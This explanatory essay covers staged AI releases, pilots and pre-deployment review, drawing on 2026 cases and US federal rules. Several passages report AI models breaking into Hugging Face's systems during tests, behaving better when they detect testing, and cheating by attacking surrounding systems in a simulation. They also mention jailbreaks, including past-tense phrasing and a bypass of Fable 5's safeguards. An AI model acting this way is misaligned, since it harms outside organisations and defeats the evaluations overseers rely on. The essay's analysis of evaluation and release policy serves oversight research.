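# Pilot releases of capable AI systems and how much review they should face beforehand

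## Staged release, review before release, and the question between them

Staged release means making an AI system available in steps, each wider than the last, with a decision between one step and the next. A company might give a new model first to its own staff, then to a few selected organisations (the industry calls them trusted partners), then to paying customers, and finally to everyone. A pilot is an early step in which people use the system for real work, but the developer limits the number of users, the length of time or the system's powers, and intends to learn from the trial before deciding on wider use.

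Developers also conduct pre-deployment assessments, which are any examinations of a system's risks that must be complete before the system goes into use. Developers use both pilots and assessments to catch problems while they are still small, but the two conflict. An assessment that must come first cannot use evidence from the pilot, while running the pilot first means that people outside the company use a system nobody has finished examining.

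How much this matters depends on what the system can do, and current models can break into the computers of real organisations on their own. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. All of these break-ins happened during tests, not while customers were using the models.

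### Why developers release in steps

Tests before release cover only what testers think of, and users do many other things. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for the gap between tests and real use. Many benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) do not measure the ability they are meant to, for instance because a model can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. Good scores are also a poor guide to behaviour with real users. In one experiment, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to endorse conspiracy theories, give unsafe medical advice or make similar errors, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Finally, no list of tests can cover every possible use. For example, users can sometimes get round a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in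 the past tense.

Models can also often tell when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classed almost 100% of the material in some traditional tests as a test, compared with 5.4% of real user conversations.

The same work is good evidence that testing can come closer to real use than before. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's reply, has the new model write its own, and counts the undesirable replies. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its forecasts of how often various kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release were off by a median factor of 1.5 (a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15), and the worst were off by a factor of roughly ten. This is OpenAI's account of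 its own method, though it registered the forecasts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, in advance.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a test of a million. Past conversations may also differ from what people do with a more capable model or a new tool. When OpenAI tried the method on coding agents, it drew on 120,000 records of its own employees' work with an earlier model, so the better test depended on an earlier stage of limited use.

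Staged release also preserves the option of withdrawing a model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. A developer that keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers can still restrict it or switch it off. But doing so becomes harder once many firms have built the model into their products. Repairs after deployment disrupt operations, as Bengio and colleagues note, and a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it.

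The early steps of a staged release will also miss some harms. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many consequential harms emerge only after other companies have built a model into applications and deployed them at scale. So how much a staged release adds depends partly on how much the pre-release tests missed and whether the early steps can reveal it. A developer with near-perfect tests would learn little by releasing slowly.

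### What an assessment contains

Pre-deployment assessments of AI models have no standard form. The large developers follow policies they wrote themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve of these. The policies differ a good deal, and companies have revised some of them since, but an assessment usually has four parts.

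To identify dangerous capabilities, the developer first names a harm it fears, such as a biological attack. It then works out what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely, and sets that ability as a threshold. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Testers then try to get the model to show the ability. They have to try hard, because a half-hearted test makes the model look weaker than it is. Of the twelve policies METR examined, nine set capability thresholds and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities. A test result shows what the model can do, but the risk also depends on who has access to it and what stands in their way.

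Reviewers then test the safeguards, which include training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on what an agent can access. The usual method is red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for ways past the safeguards. Red teams can adapt to the particular system, unlike fixed benchmarks, but finding no flaws proves little. Bengio and colleagues warn that red teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws, and that results vary with the team's membership, instructions and number of rounds.

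An impact assessment considers who will use a system, who else it will affect, and how badly it could harm them. The EU's AI Act requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights for some high-risk systems. Developers' own policies tend to cover these questions in little detail. Ziosi and colleagues find that the policies concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and pay less systematic attention to the tools it has and the setting where people use it. This gap matters especially for pilots, because a pilot changes the setting without changing the model.

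Finally, someone decides whether to release the system and records the reasons. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses it again, and if it is still too high, the developer does not release the system. Some developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers in older industries have long written safety cases, but the method is new to AI, and it cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of.

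Developers sometimes decide not to go ahead with a release. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic postponed launches in late 2026 because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, and OpenAI had halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison state conditions under which the developer will halt a deployment. But each company decides for itself whether those conditions are met, and no established mechanism lets anyone else check its judgement of acceptable risk before release.

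### Who carries it out

Developers mostly review their own systems before release, since they have the models, the computing power and the records of how people used earlier versions. US government advice also assumes this arrangement. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. One practice, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is to carry out a structured risk assessment before any training run, evaluation or deployment, and to start only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied.

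Outside evaluators do some of the testing, on terms that the developers set. Some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and they often share a single connection that cuts them off after a certain amount of use. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, said this happens because access is voluntary: "you have to stay on their good side." Testing can be expensive, too. One firm received a request for a harder test of hacking ability, which would require buying information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Outsiders also lack the private conversations that make realistic tests possible. OpenAI found, though, that a public collection of conversations could partly replace them, with an average error of 2.44 times the true rate, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data.

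Governments also test models, but the American testing body is small. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until autumn 2026, is a division of the Commerce Department with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August, but had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

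Some developers want more than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, with evaluators who work inside the companies. His proposed risk assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Government agencies or third parties would carry out mandatory tests.

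Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about decisions on internal use than about public releases. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a clever model with bad aims would do its damage during training or internal tests. If he is right, an assessment just before the first outside user gets access comes too late, whether the release is a pilot or a general one.

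### Twenty firms for sixty days

Suppose a company has built a new agent, a program that uses an AI model to take actions as well as answer questions. The agent can read a firm's email, edit its files, run code and write to its customers. The underlying model is more capable than the company's earlier ones. The company offers the agent to 20 firms for 60 days and will then decide whether to sell it to everyone. Must the company finish a full assessment before the first firm logs in, or only a smaller one, or can it leave all assessment until the 60 days are over?

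Some existing law is relevant to cases like this, including a federal memorandum and an executive order in the United States. Environmental review, the legal duty to study and publish a project's likely effects before approving it, has also long had to deal with small projects.

The definitions alone do not give an answer. Bengio and colleagues list field-testing, the trial of a system in real operating conditions, among the methods of risk assessment, so the 60-day trial is part of an assessment as well as something to assess. The limits on the trial also contain some harms better than others. A clumsy agent that deletes files can delete only those of the 20 firms, but the number of customers does not limit the damage if the agent breaks into computers outside the trial. The models that got into Hugging Face had no customers at the time.

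Under an exemption, the company could start at once and would owe no assessment until it wanted to sell the agent generally, though contract and tort law would still apply. Supporters argue that the trial's own limits offer protection, because the firms agreed to take part, the trial has an end date, and the company can switch the agent off. They also expect the 60 days of real use to show things that laboratory tests miss. The rule would have to define a pilot carefully. Otherwise a company could sign up 20 firms at a time and never reach the general release that triggers the assessment, a practice known as splitting or, among lawyers, segmentation.

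Under scaled review, the company would do part of the work before the trial, and more of it if the trial is larger or less tightly controlled. The tests for dangerous capabilities are hard to scale down because they concern the model and take about as much work for 20 firms as for 20 million users. The company might have to run them in full or reuse results from an earlier version. It could test only the safeguards the trial relies on, such as the block that keeps the agent away from systems outside the firm, and limit the impact assessment to the 20 firms and the people who deal with them. A senior manager might approve the pilot, and the board might approve general release. This approach assumes that someone can reliably judge the trial's size and containment (the measures that keep its effects within the intended bounds) before it starts.

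Under a rule of full review first, the pilot counts as a release like any other. The company completes all four parts of the assessment and signs the decision before the first firm starts, and the 60-day pilot provides more evidence for the decision on general release. The reasoning is that the most serious harms can come from a single use of a capable model, so limiting the number of customers gives little protection. The drawbacks are delay, perhaps of weeks if outside evaluators get the time they ask for, and a first decision made without any evidence from customers. A milder version of the rule attaches the full review to the model, so that one assessment would cover every later pilot of a product built on it. The company would have to repeat the assessment only when the model changed or when a new product gave it capabilities that the assessors had not examined.

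## What counts as a pilot of an AI system

If pilots are to face less review than general releases, regulators need a way to identify them. Companies' labels are a poor guide. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) calls one release both a "limited preview" and a "phased release". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) uses "research preview" for a model that the company had no plans to release generally.

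### The four marks of a pilot

Under the earlier definition, a pilot has four features: real use, limits, the aim of learning, and a later decision. Real use means that people rely on the system for work that matters to them, and its mistakes have consequences. For example, an agent is in real use when it answers a firm's actual customers, but not when it is tested on invented ones.

A pilot's bound is a limit on users, time or powers that the developer sets beforehand and can enforce. It need not cover all three. A company could let a million people try an agent that only drafts emails, or let ten firms try one that sends them. Asking users not to share a model does not set a bound if the developer cannot stop them from sharing it.

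A release has a learning purpose if the developer has a question it can answer by observing how people use the system, and a way to record the answer. For example, the developer might want to know how often a firm has to retract something the agent sent. A general hope for feedback hardly counts, because every product gets feedback.

Finally, someone has to decide after the pilot whether to widen the release, change the system or stop, and stopping has to be a real possibility. This feature is the hardest to check from outside, since few companies announce a trial that they expect to fail. A decision date, a stated criterion or a named decision-maker is reasonable evidence that the outcome is still open.

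The later decision matters most for designing a rule. If a company may postpone its full review until that decision, but nobody is required to make it, the review never falls due.

### Things that resemble pilots

A laboratory test is not a pilot, however realistic it is, because it involves no real use. OpenAI replays real past conversations with a new model to forecast its behaviour, but no user receives the new replies. A test can have real victims, as Hugging Face found, but that is a failure of containment and does not make the test a pilot.

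Internal deployment is harder to classify. Employees rely on the model for their work, as when OpenAI rolled out GPT-6 Astra to its own staff weeks before the launch. This could be a pilot if the company limited it, wanted to learn something specific and would base a decision on the results. Often, though, it is just how the company now works, and staff would keep using the model even if customers never got it. Employees also know the model's weaknesses and can ask the people who built it for help, so their experience is weak evidence of how customers will fare. But some of them work on the company's most sensitive systems, so a model can do more damage when they use it than when most customers do.

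In a permanent restricted release, a company sells only to a vetted group and intends to keep it that way, as a manufacturer does when it sells explosives only to licensed quarries. This is not a pilot, though from outside it can look exactly like the first month of one.

Engineers also release software gradually for technical reasons. They switch on a new feature for 1% of users, watch for crashes and overloaded servers, then extend it to 10% and so on. This resembles a small pilot, so the difference is partly one of degree. But the company has already decided to release the feature, and the engineers are only checking whether it runs properly.

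A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator waives some rules. The term describes a trial's legal conditions, so a pilot can take place inside or outside a sandbox. A regulator who runs a sandbox sees the results, whereas a company that runs its own pilot can keep them to itself.

### From GPT-2 to hosted models

GPT-2 was the best-known early staged release of a language model. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it published only a small version. The full version could write passable prose, and OpenAI withheld it for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

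Irene Solaiman, who worked on that release, later described a range of options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). At one end, only the developer can use the system. Next come staged access, a hosted service that people use through an interface, access through an API (a connection for other people's software), and weights that anyone can download. At the other end, the developer publishes everything, including code and training data.

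OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by publishing the weights of progressively larger models. Each stage informed the next, but none was a pilot, because a pilot must be bounded and the release of published weights cannot be. Since nobody can recall the copies, the developer cannot limit the number of users, end the trial on a set date or switch the model off, and it has no decision left to make about that model if the results are bad. Lending the weights to twenty laboratories under contract could be a pilot, but it would permanently stop being one if any of them published its copy.

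A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first host the model as a trial. The trial would miss some of what happens after publication, though, because people with their own copy can remove the safeguards and use the model unmonitored.

Releases have changed in several ways since 2019. The companies with the most capable models now mostly keep the weights and sell access, so they can run real pilots. They also release one model in several forms at once. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public with safeguards, as Fable, and to vetted organisations with some safeguards removed, as Mythos, so the model no longer fits at a single point on Solaiman's gradient. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model because it feared helping propagandists, whereas in 2026 the main fear is hacking. Developers now give the most capable models first to defenders, who can use them to repair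 software before attackers get similar tools. Releases also move faster, with GPT-2 taking about nine months to go from its first version to its last and GPT-5.6 going from about 20 companies to the public in 13 days. The US government had a say in which companies were among the 20.

Most of the 2026 releases below started small because the developer or the government thought the model was dangerous. Neither company argued that having few users was a reason to skip an assessment. Test results led to the restrictions, which is nearly the reverse of arguing that a pilot can skip review because it is small.

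### Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In a few weeks the company had used it to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic chose the participants. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that it later invited about 150 more. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by June.

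Anthropic published a 244-page model card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks), and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published one for a model it was not releasing commercially. By the time Anthropic announced the model, many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic may have finished its testing before any of them started, but outsiders could read the results only after the partners had begun using the model.

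The release of Mythos Preview was bounded and had real users. Anthropic also wanted to learn from it, and promised to report within 90 days on the flaws its partners had fixed and the lessons for the industry, but these lessons were mostly about securing software. Anthropic had already said the public should not have this model, so that was not an open question.

On balance, Mythos Preview was a restricted product from the start rather than a pilot, although Anthropic may have learned things from it that it would have learned from a pilot. It could be called a pilot because Anthropic eventually wanted everyone to be able to use models of this class safely. But Anthropic planned to develop the necessary safeguards on a less dangerous model, an upcoming version of Claude Opus, so the partners' experience with Mythos Preview was not the main evidence for a wider release.

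In early June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. When a user asked it about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, an older model answered instead. Mythos 5, the version without some of these safeguards, was for vetted organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not enforce this in real time, according to Techopedia, and switched both models off for everyone. Techzine reported that members of Anthropic's April programme could apparently still use the older Mythos Preview.

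The order came after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, once, demonstrate code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that other available models would do the same. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, agreed. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

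Two weeks later, on 26 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 US companies and federal agencies that run or defend critical infrastructure. This time the government approved the list. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, found it unclear which companies would be on it. It is also unclear what the government assessed before allowing this. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned "significant progress" on the risks, but Wingrove and Metz could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy him. More is known about Fable 5, which came back worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had retrained the classifier, a filter that detects dangerous requests, and Techopedia reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre found it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of attempts.

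The restored Mythos 5 was clearly a restricted product. The permission had no announced end date, and neither Anthropic nor the government named a question that the 100 organisations were to help answer. Anthropic later issued Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 on similar terms. In October it set up three tiers of access for which security teams can apply, and moved the members of its April programme into one of them. By late 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed a price of $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI also published prices when it began the GPT-5.6 preview, so a price alone does not make a release a product. But a price list, an application process and a series of new versions together indicate an ordinary business with selected customers.

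Exempting such releases until they become general would therefore mean that Mythos 5 never needed a review, even though Fable 5, the safer version of the same model, needed one on its first day. Reviewing Fable 5 would not help much if the reviewers tested it only with its safeguards on, because Mythos 5 lacks some of them. They would also have to examine the underlying model.

### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

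OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes closer to a pilot. In late June 2026, the White House's cybersecurity and science and technology offices asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of the safeguards. TechCentral describes a broader aim of identifying threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before companies deploy a model widely. An executive order signed earlier that month had promised a voluntary framework for testing such models, but the agencies had not yet written it.

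The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, which OpenAI did not name. They used the model through the API and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government approved each company, and OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not limits this severe.

OpenAI assessed the model before any of the 20 got it, and had been showing it to officials for a month. It rated GPT-5.6 "High" in cybersecurity, one level below its highest rating, "Critical". In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete attack by itself. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of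 request, and hired outside experts to look for others. It published a report on this work when the preview began.

The restriction ended quickly. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the government agreed to a wide release after the Commerce Department's centre ran further tests, during which OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI widened the preview to customers around the world on 8 July and released the model publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration.

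OpenAI accepted the limits but argued that government control of access should not become normal practice, because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the security teams that need them. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told The National that a few people were gaining control of a powerful technology without democratic accountability.

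The choice of customers also affects what a developer can learn from a pilot. OpenAI said the preview would test whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Twenty vetted companies can answer the second question, since they will notice when the model refuses a reasonable request. They provide little evidence about misuse, because a company that has passed a government check is unlikely to attempt it. OpenAI had to learn about misuse from its red teams, which kept working during the preview. The pilot would have the same limit if OpenAI picked the customers, because it would presumably also choose companies it trusted.

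The limited release of GPT-5.6 was a pilot in form, with real users, tight limits and a stated purpose of learning, but it was a weak one because its results may have had little effect on the later decision. OpenAI announced on the first day that it planned a general release within weeks, and the remaining obstacle was the government's consent. Public information suggests that this consent depended on the centre's tests and on meetings, which could have gone ahead without any customers. No one has reported that anything the 20 companies found changed the decision.

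The preview could also show only how the model behaved in the form customers received. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, a longer preview with more customers would probably have given no warning of it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to different groups on different terms. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led assessment, Astra built an attack that broke out of a browser and ran commands on the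 underlying computer.

OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release by several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation, the company also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Both results are OpenAI's own.

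Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that members of the company's Daybreak Access programme got the general version first, on 3 September, and that paying subscribers and developers would follow within days. Notebookcheck found that it had reached subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan a day later, though only in the tools for longer tasks and programming. This was a gradual technical rollout, because OpenAI announced the later steps together with the first and nobody can learn much from one day of use.

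OpenAI handled Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions separately, giving them first to a small group of "alpha testers" who protect critical infrastructure. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), the group included the US government and companies from an existing programme for trusted security customers, and OpenAI declined to name them. The company said it would monitor the model's performance and widen access when it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", meaning it helped defenders without helping attackers too much.

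This release meets all the criteria for a pilot. Only a limited group of users can use certain functions, and everyone else uses the same model with those functions blocked. The pilot is loosely defined, however, because OpenAI set no end date and did not say what measurements would show that the calibration was right. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the testers' results would ever lead OpenAI to stop.

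If the alpha test goes well, OpenAI plans to offer the functions through Daybreak Blue, a restricted programme for defensive security work, rather than release them generally. A rule that required the full review only before general release would not apply to the alpha test or to Daybreak Blue. To cover cases like Astra's, the rule would have to require a review before any wider use, including use by a larger group of selected customers.

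## Rules that already apply to AI trials

Two American rules already deal with AI trials, and they take opposite approaches. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office lets federal agencies try out an AI system before doing the checks required for full use. It treats a trial's small size as a reason for less checking beforehand. A 2026 executive order invites AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before releasing them even to selected partners. The two do not conflict in law, because the memorandum binds agencies that use AI and the order is addressed to companies that make it.

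### Federal agencies may pilot first

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21, applies to almost every executive agency, though not to AI inside national security systems. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. For example, software that helps diagnose patients is presumed to be high-impact. A system can be high-impact even if a human approves each decision.

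Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, let people appeal decisions and collect feedback. The budget office calls these the minimum risk management practices. Agencies had until April 2026 to document them, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

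Pilots are exempt from these practices on four conditions:

- The pilot is of limited scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go forward, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

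The memo sets no numerical threshold for "limited". A month-long trial with 500 benefit claimants would surely qualify, but an agency could also argue that two years in a single region is limited compared with national use. The memo also doesn't prevent an agency from running one pilot after another, or two offices from piloting the same tool separately, which are common ways to split a large trial into parts that each count as limited.

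The certification has no stated criteria, and the chief AI officer can give it without writing a risk assessment. The officer is also supposed to champion the agency's AI goals, and so has a reason to want the pilot approved. How well this works will vary between agencies. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) finds that some chief AI officers are career officials with technical expertise and their own staff, while others are acting appointees or combine the role with unrelated duties.

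The opt-out protects people who "may interact with the AI", which might not include everyone it affects. An applicant, for example, may never see the program a claims officer uses to score applications. Langevin discusses a planned Medicare trial of AI in prior authorisation, the process by which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. She does not say whether Medicare would use the pilot exemption, but software in such a trial could harm a patient by wrongly flagging their treatment as suspicious, even if the patient never interacted with it. Agencies may also find it impractical to let people opt out, for example if the software looks for fraud.

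The last condition narrows the exemption. An agency could hardly claim that it was impracticable to train the few people operating a pilot or to watch for errors, but it could more easily claim that a full impact assessment was impracticable in the time available. The agency makes this judgement itself, and the memo does not require it to explain the decision.

A reasonable argument for the exemption is that the memo requires tests and risk plans to reflect expected real-world outcomes, and a short trial may be the easiest way to learn what those outcomes are. Other federal rules, including those on information security, still apply to pilots.

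But an agency can meet all four conditions without saying what it wants to learn or setting a date for a decision. The review is due when the agency moves from the pilot to full deployment, and the word "duration" is the only part of the conditions that requires the pilot to end.

### Waivers leave a better record than pilots

An agency can also avoid the minimum practices by granting itself a waiver, but the grounds are much narrower and the agency has to tell others about it.

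| | Pilot exemption | Waiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Chief AI officer | Chief AI officer, in coordination with other officials, and without delegating the decision |
| What the agency must show | Limited scale and duration, with an opt-out where possible | In writing, from a risk assessment, that a practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations |
| What it covers | All the practices, except where they are practicable | One or more practices for a specific application |
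| Renewal | No rule | Yearly certification |
| Report to the budget office | Entry in the yearly inventory | Within 30 days of granting or revoking it |
| Publication | Inventory entry, with some exceptions | Summary and justification |

An agency that wants to skip one practice for an established system must assess the risk, report to the budget office and publish its reasons, whereas an agency that skips several practices for a pilot needs a certificate. The lighter procedure is sensible if pilots are small, because a heavy one would discourage agencies from trying things out. But because the memo does not define "small", an agency with a doubtful case has an incentive to call it a pilot.

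Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, most agencies must compile a yearly inventory of their AI uses, including pilots, and post a public version on their websites. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The inventory form has a field for a pilot's start date, but none for its end date or the number of people involved. The questions about testing, impact assessment and independent review apply only to high-impact uses that an agency has fully deployed.

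An outsider can therefore count an agency's pilots and see how long each has been running, but cannot tell how large they are or whether anyone tested the systems first. A pilot that starts and finishes between two inventories might never appear. The guidance is also confusing because the footnote defining a pilot refers readers to the memo's paragraph on waivers, while the exemption is in the paragraph before it.

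Agencies may withhold an inventory entry if publishing it would conflict with the law, but not to avoid embarrassment. If a withheld use has a waiver, the agency must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each. There is no such count for withheld pilots.

### The 2024 memo put the pilot inside the testing

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a Biden administration memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget issued as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). M-24-10 had no exemption for pilots. By December 2024, agencies had to follow its minimum practices for any AI that affected rights or safety, or stop using that AI. M-24-10 also encouraged agencies to carry out the final stages of testing through pilots and limited releases, "with strong monitoring, evaluation, and safeguards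 in place", before a wider release. Langevin nonetheless describes pilots as a new element of the 2025 memo.

Under the 2024 memo, an agency would have written an impact assessment, tested the system in conditions as close as possible to real use, possibly ending with a pilot, and had the results independently evaluated. Under the 2025 memo, it can run the pilot before most of this work. The 2024 memo came close to requiring full review first, while the 2025 memo exempts pilots but includes elements of scaled review.

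M-24-10 did not make entirely clear how much an agency had to finish before a pilot. The memo excluded AI that an agency used solely to meet the memo's requirements, such as an application in "controlled testing conditions". A pilot with real claimants probably did not qualify for this exclusion, because a live service is hardly a controlled condition and the memo emphasized safeguards. An agency might still have argued that the pilot was part of its testing.

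The 2024 memo also set stricter time limits. Agencies that could not comply by the deadline could ask the budget office for a non-renewable extension of up to a year by submitting a justification and a plan for complying. The 2025 memo sets no comparable limit on pilots.

M-24-10 and M-25-21 allow a waiver on the same two grounds, including an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", so the wording does not support Langevin's view that the 2025 standard is broader and more permissive. The rules for pilots changed more. M-24-10 required agencies to offer ways to opt out of AI-enabled decisions that affected people's rights. M-25-21 dropped this from its general practices but kept an opt-out, where possible, for pilots. Oddly, someone could have a right to leave a trial and then lose it when the agency adopted the system for everyone.

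### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns defending government computers. Its third section gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for powerful new models.

The agencies first had to develop classified benchmarks of a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are above the threshold after consulting other officials. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days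 before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can then choose those partners together.

Earlier arrangements were less definite about when the government would see a model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology that gave the institute access to major models before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not cover all the leading developers.

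The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. The order sets no rule for what happens if the government finds something alarming, and it does not require the developer to fix the problem or delay release. It does not define who can be a trusted partner. It also does not mention a second examination if the developer changes the model after the first, though developers often change a model or its safeguards between a preview and a general release.

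The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon. A company's internal use of the model does not start the 30 days, even though the Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's own tests.

In the example of the 20 firms, the order's effect would depend on the underlying model. If the model was covered and the company took part, government testers could examine it before the first firm logged in, and officials might help to choose the firms. The testers might not examine the agent itself, including its powers to read email and write to customers, because the benchmarks measure what the model can do. If the model fell below the threshold, the order would not apply to the pilot. The order resembles the milder version of full review first, except that it covers only one kind of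 danger.

Participation is formally voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its third section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. But the ban on foreign users of Anthropic's models and the limits on the GPT-5.6 preview, both from later that June, gave companies reason to doubt how free they are to refuse. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the questions still open in late July.

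### A framework nobody outside can read

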